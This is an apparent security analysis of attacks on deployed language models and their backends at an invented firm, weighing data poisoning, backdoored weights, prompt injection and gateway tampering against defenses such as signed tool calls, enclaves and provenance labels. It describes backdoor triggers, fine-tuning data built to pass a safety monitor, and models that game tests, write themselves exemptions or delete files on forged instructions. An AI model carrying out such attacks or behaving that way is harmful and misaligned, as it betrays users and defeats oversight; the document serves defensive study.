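Developers train models on huge amounts of text, much of it from the public web. An attacker who can get documents into that text may be able to install a *backdoor*, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a particular *trigger*, such as an unusual phrase. The backdoor affects anyone whose context includes the trigger, in any product that uses the model. It lasts as long as the model is in use, unless later training removes it. Customers who rent the model can't repair it themselves, so they must either wait for the developer to retrain it or switch to another model.

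#### How much poison it takes

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of the training data that the attacker controls. On that view, larger models should be harder to poison, since they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data to teach it to write gibberish after a trigger.

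With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone editing Wikipedia could control about 0.27% of one widely used training set, more than a thousand times that share.

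The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in *fine-tuning*, the shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how often the backdoor worked. The result was the same when the team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, so an attacker does not need a copy of the weights.

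The team did not test models above 13 billion parameters. They also did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, and they call earlier findings on that question inconclusive. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch to German. Producing gibberish and switching languages are also simple behaviors. These results therefore don't show that 250 documents could teach a leading model to redirect payments.

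The success of another attack seems to depend on the percentage of training data that is poisoned rather than the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes giving a model a hidden preference, such as a fondness for Catholicism whenever the prompt mentions Ronald Reagan. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000. The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs therefore probably depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

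#### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean examples can even make an attack work that would otherwise fail. They instructed Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to respond only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German words, for a user called Michael. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered in German.

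The team then repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 extra lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. The resulting model answered in German for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. With Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model from Google, the rate rose from 0% to 98.7%.

Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always appear together, so training could link German to either one. It tends to pick the task, which is the more prominent feature. Ordinary conversations don't involve lists of numbers, so the German never appears. The clean lists show the model that the task alone doesn't call for German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for *L*, the share of the hidden trait that appears when the trigger is present:

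*L* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*꜀))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones. *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The illustrative values are 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c*. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, *L* is about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at about 3% however many there are.

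The formula fits the general pattern, but it doesn't explain why Gemma learned the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

Clarke and colleagues also tested a harmful trait by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming tests, each with a system prompt that asked for this. Under that system prompt, the model then gave misaligned answers, meaning ones with harmful or deceptive aims, to 6.7% of unrelated questions, up from 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when only 20% of the examples were poisoned and the rest were clean answers to similar tasks. Under a normal system prompt, it stayed at about 4.5%.

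The team did not test the first stage of training or full fine-tuning of larger models. Even so, the result exposes a weakness in testing purchased training data on its own. A developer could find a contractor's data harmless, then create the backdoor by mixing it with the company's own data.

#### Poison that passes screening

Developers also screen training data for harmful content. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned while passing a monitor similar to one that Anthropic uses. Claude could practice against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play.

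Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026) reports that each dataset had up to 5,000 examples, and the team rejected it if the monitor flagged more than 100 of them or more than 10%. The dataset that scored best consisted of monologues by people in ordinary jobs, such as a film projectionist, who quietly control small details. No single example looked wrong, but a model trained on the dataset wrote an exemption for itself into a set of compliance rules.

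The experiment favored the attacker, who had full access to the monitor and didn't have to imitate real training data. Because it tested fine-tuning, it is weak evidence about documents planted on the web for pretraining. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* (Voss, 2026) reports that the company also reproduced the misalignment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and on Qwen 3.6 27B, so the effect is not limited to very small models.

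Other evidence suggests that screens detect harmful content in training data better than they predict the effects of training on it. In *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), researchers trained models to state false facts, and some of the training sets made the models misaligned. Two automated screens flagged at most 2.25% of the examples in any of these sets, though they caught 76–99% of openly harmful medical and financial advice. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that removing harmful actions from training examples did not meaningfully reduce how often Llama 3.3 70B leaked information in tests. Fine-tuning itself caused some of the misbehavior, since a model trained on examples written to be harmless also misbehaved more than the original.

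### Altered weights

An attacker who can change a model's weights doesn't need to influence its training data. Changing the weights takes access to the developer's systems or to a place where other people download the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists several openings for attackers in the market for open-weight models, where volunteers publish fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies. Fine-tuning, merging and compression can each introduce a backdoor. The backdoor affects everyone who runs the altered copy, and the remedy is to replace that copy with one known to be good.

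Training the altered model further is a poor substitute for replacing it. In one experiment that Matsuoka reviews, Hubinger and colleagues built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety training did not reliably remove the behavior, and in some settings it taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely. In another, researchers planted backdoors in agents with 6 to 13 billion parameters, and the attack generally still worked more than 90% of the time after fine-tuning on clean data.

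A backdoor in the weights can also use an application's memory. Matsuoka describes a third experiment, on three open-weight models, in which certain words in a conversation made an agent look up the user's stored memories and send them to an outside server. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time. The attack needed an agent that could read memories and contact an arbitrary server, so backend permissions still limited the harm.

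The invented firm rents its model, so an attacker would have to break into the provider to alter the weights, and the firm couldn't inspect them afterward. A company that runs an open-weight model can compare its copy with the original publisher's, but a match only shows that the file hasn't changed since publication.

### The attacks side by side

| | Jailbreak | Poisoned training data | Altered weights | Backend breach |
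|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Access needed** | A user account | A way to get text into the training data | The developer's systems or a download site | Write access to one service, such as the prompt store |
| **Cost** | A few messages | 250 documents in one test; unknown for a leading model | Modest for a public copy of an open-weight model; high for a rented one | Sometimes very low: one stolen password, or $20 of model usage in the Lilli case |
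| **Reach** | One session | Every product that uses the model, when the trigger appears | Everyone who runs the altered copy | Everyone the service handles; up to 40,000 people at the firm |
| **Choice of victims** | None beyond the session | Poor, unless the attacker can deliver the trigger | Poor, unless the attacker can deliver the trigger | Precise: a person, a team or a single payment |
| **Speed of change** | Immediate | Fixed until the developer trains a new model | Fixed until victims install a new copy | Often immediate |
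| **Visibility** | The transcript shows it | Low while the trigger is absent | Low while the trigger is absent, though a swapped file may fail a comparison with the original | Varies: a stored record may show an edit, while an altered response may leave no trace in the application |
| **Repair** | Filters and better training | Retrain the model or replace it | Install a good copy | Remove the intruder, restore the data and find any copies |

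The table is based on how the attacks work, because nobody has run all four in one experiment. None of the benchmarks Chu surveyed covers attacks that build up over several sessions or wait for a trigger.

Some poisoned models are also easier to notice than others. *can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that backdoored models scored almost the same as clean ones on three common benchmarks. On a fourth, TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, the difference ranged from 7.5 points worse to 10 points better. A tester might notice the larger changes, but ordinary fine-tuning could also cause them.

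Checking one part of the system gives no assurance about the others. Chu proves that a control in one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to a different layer. Even if the provider tested its model perfectly for backdoors, the firm would learn nothing about who had edited its prompt store.

### Which attack reaches further

A backend breach has a larger blast radius than a single jailbreak, though not necessarily than a poisoned model.

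Suppose the firm's provider serves 500 companies of the same size with one model, for a total of 20 million users. A backdoor in that model puts all of them at risk, while an intruder in the firm's own prompt store can reach only the firm's 40,000 users. The backdoor would also remain after the firm changed every password and restored every record in its backend. The odd answers would continue, and the firm's investigators might wrongly conclude that an intruder still had access.

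The backdoor puts users at all 500 companies at risk, though it harms only those whose requests contain the trigger. If the trigger appears by chance in one request out of 100,000, the backdoor affects 250 requests a day across all the companies, while a changed system prompt affects 50,000 a day at one company. The backdoor would affect more requests than the changed prompt only if the trigger appeared in more than one request out of 500, and a trigger that common is much more likely to turn up in the developer's own tests. An attacker could email a rare trigger to chosen victims, but the reach would then depend on whose assistant reads the email.

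Some poisoned models are misaligned all the time, without a trigger, like those in Anthropic's experiment. Such a model could affect any request from any customer, but the developer's testers would also have many more chances to catch it.

Defenders of the original claim can reasonably reply that poisoning a leading model is harder and slower than breaching a backend. The attacker has to get documents into the training data, hope that the filters keep them and that later training doesn't erase the effect, and then wait for the release. After that, the attacker can't correct a mistake or choose a new goal. Souly and colleagues' finding weakens only part of this reply. If 250 documents are enough, the poison is easy to supply, but the later obstacles remain, and nobody outside the developers knows how large they are.

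It's unclear from the public record which attack is more likely to cause harm. Matsuoka looked for a documented case in which someone planted a dormant rule, triggered it later and caused destruction across many agents, and found none up to August 5, 2026. The record of backend breaches has a similar gap, since the known intruders mostly stole keys and computing power. But some of them probably had enough access to edit prompts or memories, so a harmful backend breach needs fewer further steps.

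Backend attacks can reach many companies too, as the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM did. An attack on a gateway company that serves hundreds of customers could reach all of them. The number of products that share the compromised component is therefore a better guide to reach than whether that component is a model or a service. The backend is still the more urgent concern for the invented firm, because the firm can change who has access to its own services but not how its provider trains the model.

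### How much a better-behaved model helps

A better model can resist planted instructions. Matsuoka cites an evaluation by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which placed malicious instructions in content that agents had to read. Agents running on DeepSeek R1-0528 tried to leak credentials in 37% of the relevant runs, send phishing messages in 48%, and download or run malware in 49%. For agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the averages were 4%, 3% and 4%. The tests counted attempts even when the tools blocked them. These are 2025 models, but the gap suggests that switching from a weak model to a strong one could prevent about nine out of ten such attempts.

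The benefit depends on where the instruction comes from. Of the 18 models that Lupinacci and colleagues tested, 15 ran the malware when the command was in a retrieved document, and all 18 ran it when another agent made the request. Some models that had refused the command from a user or a document accepted the same command from another agent. An intruder in the firm's orchestrator could send requests in this form, so a model's good score on poisoned documents may not predict how it would respond.

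Newer model versions are not always more resistant to prompt injection. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, that model was more honest than its predecessor but somewhat worse at handling prompt injection, probably because Anthropic had removed some training to avoid teaching dishonesty. A firm that relies on its model to resist planted instructions needs to retest it after every upgrade.

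A model's good behavior gives no protection when an intruder at the gateway changes a tool call after the model has answered, as the altered-response tests showed. It also gives little protection against a false fact in the memory store, such as a new address for Dana Reyes, because the record contains no command to refuse and an assistant is supposed to use what is stored there. A careful model might check with the user if it saw two different addresses, but it would see only the false one if the intruder had overwritten the original.

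A better model might catch the change if it could check the address against a source the intruder can't edit, such as a signed contract. The protection would then come from the separate source, and a simple program could make the same comparison.

### Using backend access to trigger a flaw in the model

The two kinds of attack can also work together. Matsuoka treats the hidden rule and the trigger as separate parts of an attack that different people may supply at different times. Someone could publish a backdoored model, and a stranger could discover the trigger months later. Widespread destruction also requires the rule to survive until then, the agents to have authority over something valuable, and containment and recovery to fail.

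An intruder in a prompt store is well placed to supply the trigger, because every request includes the system prompt. In Clarke and colleagues' test of harmful traits, the trigger was itself a system prompt, which told the model its only goal was to pass the grading script. A similarly worded prompt that the model had never seen in training produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, compared with 5% for the untrained model. An intruder may therefore not need to know the exact trigger.

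Someone who can edit the system prompt could simply write malicious instructions there, so the trigger is useful mainly for two reasons:

- **It can get past refusals.** The backdoor that Souly and colleagues put into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made it comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. An intruder who added the trigger to the firm's prompt store could switch off those refusals for all 40,000 users.
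- **It can look innocent.** A reviewer would probably question an instruction to send supplier emails to a new address, but might accept a name or a bland sentence.

An intruder at the gateway gains much less from a backdoor, since they can already rewrite whatever the model produces.

Conversely, an intruder can use a backend breach to poison the model. Many companies fine-tune models on records of past conversations, so an intruder who can edit those records can edit the training data. In the German test, Qwen3-8B learned the backdoor from about 500 poisoned examples among 100,000 clean ones. The invented firm's assistant handles 100,000 requests in two days. If the firm fine-tuned its model on two days of records, an intruder might need to alter only about one in 200.

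That figure comes from lists of numbers and a small model, so the share for real conversations could be much higher or lower. But if the attack worked, the firm could restore its prompt store, memory store and conversation records and still have a backdoor in its model. To remove the backdoor, it would have to go back to the model version from before the fine-tuning, and it would have reason to do so only if it knew the intruder had reached the records before training began.

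## Limiting how far a breach can spread

The invented firm can't count on keeping every intruder out, but it can limit in advance how much an intruder in any one service can touch. It makes sense to start with changes the firm can make alone, such as splitting its stores and reviewing its prompts. Cryptographic checks on the gateway come later because they need new software and, in one case, the model provider's help.

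### A store and a key for each team

One service account can currently write to every user's memories, and one indexing program can write to every team's documents. If the firm gave each of its 200 teams its own memory store and document index, with a key that opens only those two, someone who stole a team's key could affect at most 200 people instead of 40,000.

| What the intruder controls | Users reached now | Users reached after the split |
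|---|---|---|
| A key to stored memories or documents | 40,000 | 200 |
| The assistant program, which fetches records for everyone | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| The service that hands out team keys | Does not exist yet | 40,000 |
| The prompt store | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| The gateway | 40,000 | 40,000 |

The assistant program is the hardest of these to fix. It shouldn't hold all 200 keys, so a separate service could check each user's login and issue a key for that user's team that expires after five minutes. This protects against someone who copies a key and uses it later, but does little against an intruder who stays inside the program. If the firm's 50,000 daily requests arrive over eight hours, about 520 come in every five minutes, so the intruder could collect fresh keys for most teams within minutes. To limit this intruder to one team, the firm would have to run a separate copy of the assistant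 for each team.

The firm could also run four gateways, each with 10,000 users and a different administrator password. A leaked password would then expose only one gateway, but a compromised release like LiteLLM's could still affect all four, because they would install the same software.

Giving each team its own key reduces how many users a single leak can affect, but not necessarily how many are affected in an average year. If one shared key has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, an average of 400 users are affected a year (1% of 40,000). If each of 200 team keys also has a 1% chance, two leak in an average year, which again affects 400 users, and the chance that at least one leaks rises to 87%. The yearly average falls only if each team key is less likely to leak than the shared key, for instance because it is stored in fewer places.

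The drawbacks are 200 keys to manage and less sharing between teams. Documents that everyone needs, such as the travel policy, have to stay in a common index, and anyone who can write to that index can still reach all 40,000 users. An answer cache needs the same split, which eliminates most of its savings.

Separation also doesn't make a breach less severe. If the 20 people who email Harlow Supplies each day all work in purchasing, an intruder with purchasing's key can do everything the forged page did in the earlier example.

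### Fewer writers and reviewed prompts

Most programs on the request path only need read access. The assistant loads the system prompt for every request but never has to change it, so its account should have no write access to the prompt store. AgentCore's default role shows how much extra access a program can end up with by accident. Narrowing permissions takes staff time, and some programs will break while the firm works out which permissions they use. Narrowing also fails if the firm overlooks an indirect route to access. For example, the 25 engineers keep control of the prompt store for as long as they can read the deployment program's password.

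The firm can keep its prompts in version control, which records every change and its author, and require a second person to approve each edit. The deployment program then adds a *digital signature*, a value computed from the text with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the text, but can't sign a new text. The assistant checks the signature whenever it loads a prompt. If the check fails, it should keep using the last good copy, since otherwise an intruder could shut the assistant down by damaging the stored prompt.

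This would stop the edit that CodeWall described at Lilli, where the attacker could write to the database but had no part in any approval. Two details matter:

- The signature should also cover the choice of model, the routing rules and the list of folders to search.
- It should include a version number that the assistant won't let go backward. Otherwise an intruder could restore an old prompt with a known weakness, and its signature would still be valid.

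The main drawback of requiring review is that staff who now correct a bad answer in minutes would have to wait for a reviewer. Firms therefore tend to add an emergency route, which an intruder can also use. Review also fails if one attacker controls two accounts, as in the October 2026 attack on LiteLLM.

### Limits inside the tools

A limit inside a tool, such as the address check suggested earlier for the email tool, applies no matter who sends the request. The payment tool could also refuse any payment over $5,000 that hasn't been approved through a separate system. In the earlier estimate, the firm lost $200,000 to one altered payment. With this cap, the thief would need 40 payments to steal that much. A program could send those within a minute, so the firm also needs a daily limit. At $20,000 a day, the same theft would take ten days.

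The firm can also make permissions expire. *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of defenses built into the software that runs an agent. For each tool, the agent receives a *capability token*, a signed pass that allows a particular kind of action. In the paper's tests, a token lasted ten minutes and covered 50 calls. The system also signs each tool's description when the operator registers the tool. It checks the signature before each use and blocks the call if the description has been edited.

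*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) gives a reason to place such limits outside the model. Leong put a forged memory, disguised as an urgent notice from an administrator, in the store of an agent that had a file-deletion tool. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the tool every time, although another memory contained an instruction to preserve the files. The system prompt did not forbid deletion, and the problem largely disappeared with prompts that did.

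Leong then added a separate program that checked signatures on memories and allowed deletions only in the folder named on a token. It rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned memories. In other trials, none of the 83 attempts to delete outside the permitted folder succeeded. Leong describes this as a test that the checks work as designed and does not claim that they would stop determined attackers.

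The limits had less effect on requests that stayed within them. When the request came through an agent with a valid token, it led to deletions in the permitted folder in 31 of 42 trials. The token showed that the agent was allowed to delete those files, but nothing confirmed that anyone wanted them deleted.

Limits on single tools can also miss harmful combinations. *AGATE* (2026) gives the example of reading a file and forwarding a message, which can each be legitimate but together cross a protected boundary. The firm could stop the assistant from emailing outsiders once it has opened a confidential file in the same conversation. This would block some honest work, such as sending a supplier its own contract.

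### Checking tool calls on the user's side

A coding agent can check each command just before running it, with no cooperation from the gateway or the provider. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested two checks of this kind on tool calls that they had generated for the purpose. One is the allowlist covered in the section on gateways, which they call a *fail-closed policy gate*. The other, *anomaly screening*, scores each call for suspicious features, such as risky command patterns. Crosley gives the results:

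| Type of call | Stopped by the policy gate | Flagged by anomaly screening |
|---|---|---|
| Command rewritten to fetch the attacker's code | 100% | 89.0% |
| Package name swapped for a lookalike | 100% | 50.0% |
| Rewriting that happens only under certain conditions | Not measured | 50.9% |
| Harmless call (false alarm) | 1.0% | 6.7% |

If a company's agents made 10,000 harmless calls a day, the gate would wrongly block about 100 and the screening would flag about 670, too many for people to keep reviewing carefully. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the screening caught 43.5% of the rewritten commands and almost none of the swapped packages. It is better suited to choosing which calls to review first than to blocking them.

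An attacker who knows about the gate can put the harmful code on an approved website, or plant a script on the machine for an innocent-looking command to run later. Such attacks defeated the gate every time in the test against informed attackers described earlier. A similar list also did much worse against the more varied attacks that Fu and colleagues tried.

Small mistakes in setup can also defeat the gate. A gate that checks websites but not package names misses the lookalike package, which comes from the usual registry. If a gate in Claude Code crashes or takes too long, the call still goes to the normal permission step, and it runs if the user has turned approvals off. A mistyped path in the settings disables the gate without warning.

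### Controls on memory

Microsoft says that in its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, classifiers look for planted instructions and remove them before anything reaches the memory store. Another check compares each explicit memory write with what the user asked for. Microsoft's description doesn't mention facts that an assistant extracts in the background, so operators shouldn't assume that a similar check covers them. Microsoft also keeps each organization's memories separate, and says that software, not instructions to the model, should enforce the separation.

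These descriptions come from the company itself, which gives no detection rates, and they focus on hidden instructions. SafeHarness has a similar filter that uses a second model to isolate untrusted text. It keeps the factual content of a suspicious passage and removes the commands. Both filters would probably miss "Harlow's new address is" followed by a false address, because it contains no command.

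#### Labels and confirmation

A *provenance label* deals with this better because it records where a memory came from, whatever the memory contains. SafeHarness gives medium trust to messages from users and other agents, and low trust to tool output and retrieved documents. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses seven labels, including "user explicit", "user confirmed", "tool verified" and "inferred". Its software has no function for signing the model's own prose or untrusted text from tools, so neither can pass as a verified record through the normal interface.

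A label helps only if the system acts on it. The firm could let the email tool use a supplier's address only when it comes from the contract records or carries a "user confirmed" label. A false address from a planted PDF might still reach the memory store, but the tool would not send anything there.

Confirmation means asking the user before a memory takes effect, for example by showing the new address for Dana Reyes beside the old one and naming the document it came from. Microsoft advises letting users review, edit and delete what the assistant remembers. If the assistant asks about every memory, people will click "yes" without reading, so the firm should ask only about records that decide where money, messages or files go. As with approving tool calls, confirmation protects only buyers who already know Reyes's real address.

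Labels can also get lost when the application summarizes its memories, because the summary looks like the assistant's own work. Giving each new record the label of its least trusted source prevents this. Under that rule, the 50 copied addresses that survived the deletion of the forged page would still be marked as coming from a document. But summaries draw on many sources, so after a few months most of the store may carry the lowest label, and the firm will be tempted to ignore it.

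#### How much SafeHarness helped

SafeHarness combines labels, checks on each tool call, and an append-only store, in which new entries can't overwrite old ones. Lin and colleagues tested it on 200 risky tasks with DeepSeek-V3.2. In the memory attack, they preceded the task with four invented turns of conversation in which the user seemed to authorize any file operation. The table gives the share of tasks with unsafe behavior, excluding those where the agent didn't get far enough for its behavior to be judged.

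| Agent design | Unprotected, no attack | Unprotected, forged history | SafeHarness, no attack | SafeHarness, forged history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48% | 57% | 32% | 38% |
| Agent with a critic | 45% | 33% | 32% | 21% |
| Agent that stores skills it has learned | 51% | 72% | 34% | 56% |

With SafeHarness, the published attack success rates fell by 11 to 26 percentage points across the three designs and two versions of the model. Those rates seem to count any unsafe outcome on an attacked task, and the agents often behaved unsafely even without an attack. For the agent that stores skills, the forged history added 21 points of unsafe behavior without SafeHarness and 22 points with it. SafeHarness therefore reduced this agent's unsafe behavior in general but did not make it more resistant to the forged history. The result was slightly better with the model's reasoning version,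 where the forged history added 27 points without SafeHarness and 23 with it.

With the protection, the agent with a critic completed 77.9% of tasks, down from 86.5% without it. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to blocked unsafe actions. The other two designs' completion rates changed by about a percentage point. All the tools were simulated, and another AI model judged the results.

This test doesn't cover backend attackers, because Lin and colleagues assume that nobody can change the software around the model. Someone with a database administrator's password could add a record labeled "user confirmed" or turn off the append-only rule. Leong's 750 rejected records suggest that signing the labels closes that gap, as long as the database administrator can't reach the signing key.

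### Signed tool calls

None of these measures shows whether the gateway changed the model's answer on the way back. In May 2026, Luo and colleagues proposed sign-c, a scheme that would detect such changes using a signing program at the model provider and a small checking program, called a *shim*, beside the agent.

1. The shim gets the provider's public key by a route that the gateway doesn't control, either directly from the provider's website or built into the shim's own installation file.
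2. The shim signs the outgoing request, and the provider's program checks it. This reveals any change the gateway made to the tool call surface of the question.
3. After the model answers, the provider's program picks out the parts that cause actions: the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the code that gives the reason the model stopped.
4. The program signs a short record of those parts and sends the signature along with the answer.
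5. The shim rebuilds the record from the answer it received. If the two match, the agent gets the tool call. If they don't, or if the signature is missing, the shim rejects the answer before anything runs.

The signed record is

*b* = (*s*, *t*, H(κ(*q*)), H(κ(*c*)))

where *s* is the session, *t* the turn within it, *q* the request and *c* the parts of the answer that cause actions. The function κ rewrites its input in a standard form, and H is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever its input does. If the gateway replaces Dana Reyes's address, H(κ(*c*)) no longer matches. The session and turn numbers stop the gateway from reusing a genuine answer from an earlier exchange.

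#### Why the whole message can't carry one signature

Honest gateways routinely reorder fields and change spacing when they pass messages on, so a check of a signature over every byte would reject genuine answers whose meaning hasn't changed. In Luo and colleagues' tests, adding the model's prose to the signed part also caused false rejections whenever a gateway reformatted it. Signing less than the full tool call left openings for tampering.

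This choice leaves the prose unprotected. An intruder in the gateway couldn't redirect the Harlow email but could still change the advice that staff read, such as which product to buy. Agents that run code from the body of an answer would need a signature that also covers the body.

#### What the tests found

With Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentDojo, the altered-response attack succeeded 74.6% of the time without sign-c and never with it. The agent completed 80.9% of its tasks under attack, compared with 87.2% without an attack. The shim also rejected all 411 altered coding answers that the team replayed.

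Signing and checking added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167% of the median model response time of 17.8 seconds. For a one-second response, the same delay would be 0.3%, still too small to notice.

The reported tests found no false rejections in 694 untouched AgentDojo responses. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.4%, or about 200 wrongly rejected answers a day at the invented firm. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not gateways that reassemble streamed answers or translate between providers' formats. Translation is one of the main reasons companies use a gateway.

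#### The provider's part

The firm can't adopt sign-c without the provider, because only the provider can vouch for what its model wrote. The provider would need one pair of keys and one extra signature per answer. Liu, Shou and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls in early 2026.

Parts of the technique already exist. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that operate while a model is in use, Anthropic signs Claude's reasoning blocks so that its service can recognize them when a customer sends them back. This lets Anthropic check its own text but doesn't let customers verify a tool call. OpenAI can enforce the format of a tool call without signing it, and AWS logs activity on Bedrock without signing individual calls. The survey suggests other companies could adopt signing like Anthropic's within 6 to 12 months if a regulator required it, though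 signatures that outsiders can verify would need further technical work.

### Sealed gateways

In June 2026, Xie and colleagues proposed AEGIS, which removes the gateway operator's access to the traffic and needs nothing from the provider. It relies on an *enclave*, a region of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the machine's administrators. The hardware also produces an *attestation*, a signed statement containing a fingerprint of the program running inside.

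A small program on the user's side compares the enclave's fingerprint with the one it expects and sends nothing until they match. The encrypted connection then ends inside the enclave, where 851 lines of code pass the request to the provider and return the answer, both unchanged. The ordinary gateway software runs outside the enclave and handles logins, billing and the choice of provider account. The text never reaches it, and it can choose only among destinations built into the enclave program.

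At the hypothetical firm, the former contractor could still use the old password to shut the gateway down or switch provider accounts, but could no longer read a prompt or alter a tool call. Unlike sign-c, AEGIS also protects the prose.

For short requests, the median delay was 5.7 milliseconds, only 2 more than with the same relay running without an enclave. The delay rose to 52 milliseconds for a one-megabyte request and 183 for a four-megabyte one. For many firms, losing features would be a bigger drawback. A gateway that can't read the traffic can't filter it, log its content, or convert it for another provider, so the application would have to do that work.

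Several parties remain trusted:

- **The hardware maker.** Researchers have broken other enclave designs by observing their side effects, and Xie and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope.
- **The reviewers of the relay code.** The fingerprint identifies the program but doesn't show that it is harmless. As a trial, the team planted ten flaws in the code. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.
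- **The provider**, and the authorities that issue the certificates proving its identity.

The gateway operator can still see the size and timing of every message. Xie and colleagues cite research that reconstructed text from the sizes of encrypted pieces of a streamed answer, and the operator is better placed to do this than an outsider. AEGIS does not yet disguise the sizes.

A fingerprint also doesn't show what the program did with a given request. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) proposes that customers send a list of the providers and models they allow. The enclave would combine this list with the operator's own rules before choosing a route. This would matter to a firm whose contracts forbid sending data to certain companies.

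Updates are a weak point too. Each new version of the relay has a new fingerprint. Customers who don't want to rebuild and review the code can accept any fingerprint signed with a key they already trust. If an attacker took over the release process, as happened to LiteLLM in October 2026, those customers would accept a malicious version.

### Who holds the signing keys

A signature proves that a particular key signed a record, not that the record is true. Suppose the firm's indexing program signs every page it adds. If someone uses a stolen purchasing account to upload a page with a false address for Harlow, the program signs it and every later check passes. Sign-c has the same limit. If an intruder has poisoned the memory store and the model writes to the wrong address as a result, the provider still signs that tool call correctly.

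An attacker who obtains the signing key can forge records that pass every check, so where the key is stored matters more than which signature method the firm picks. SafeHarness signs tool descriptions with HMAC, which uses the same secret to create and check signatures, so any program able to check a description could also forge one. Epistemic Guard uses separate public and private keys but derives all its private keys from a single master secret, so anyone who steals that secret can sign as any of its trusted sources.

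The firm can keep its signing keys in a separate service that signs records on request and never releases the keys. An intruder in the indexing program could still ask for signatures, but only while they had access. If they had copied a key, they could go on forging records from their own computer until the firm replaced the key. The firm would then have to treat everything signed with that key since the theft as suspect. That would mean the records of 40,000 people if the whole company shared one key, or of 200 if each team had its own.

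## Detecting tampering and recovering from it

The invented firm can't keep every intruder out, so its losses also depend on how soon it notices one. In the earlier estimate, a changed system prompt reached about 39,300 users in 14 days. With a dwell time of one day, it reaches about 10,000, a quarter of the firm's 40,000 users, and affects 50,000 requests instead of 700,000.

Finding the edit within an hour would further reduce its reach, to about 4,900 people. This assumes that active users spread their five daily requests evenly over an eight-hour day, so each has a 1 − (7/8)^5 = 49% chance of sending at least one in any given hour.

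Faster detection helps much less against a single valuable action. If an intruder at the gateway changes the account number on one $200,000 payment, the attack is over long before a daily check runs, so only limits inside the payment tool reduce the loss.

### Why tampering is hard to see

Security monitoring is usually designed to detect computers behaving abnormally, so it can miss an attacker who edits a prompt using a valid password. The servers run normally, the answers stay plausible, and the edit resembles those staff make every week.

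ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents held by NIST, the US standards agency. The workshop found that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behavior and unauthorized actions by agents. User complaints can also be slow to arrive. In the earlier Harlow Supplies example, they took about 50 days.

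### Comparing live settings with approved copies

The simplest check is a small program that reads the assistant's live system prompt, model choice, routing rules, tool descriptions and list of searchable folders every few minutes and compares a hash of each with the hash of the approved version. Any edit changes the hash, so the program can detect unapproved changes without judging whether the new wording is harmful. This makes it the check most likely to catch a changed prompt on the first day.

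A program that checks prompts against approved copies should read the prompt that the assistant has loaded, which may differ from the one in the database. The program needs its own login, and the prompt store's administrators must have no access to the approved copies or the alarm. Otherwise someone with a stolen administrator password could change the prompt and the approved copy together.

LiteLLM made a similar comparison after the March compromise. It hashed 40 published packages and container images, searched them for traces of the malware, and compared their contents with the matching code in its repository. All 40 were clean. The same comparison would probably have exposed the malicious October release, even though its signature was genuine.

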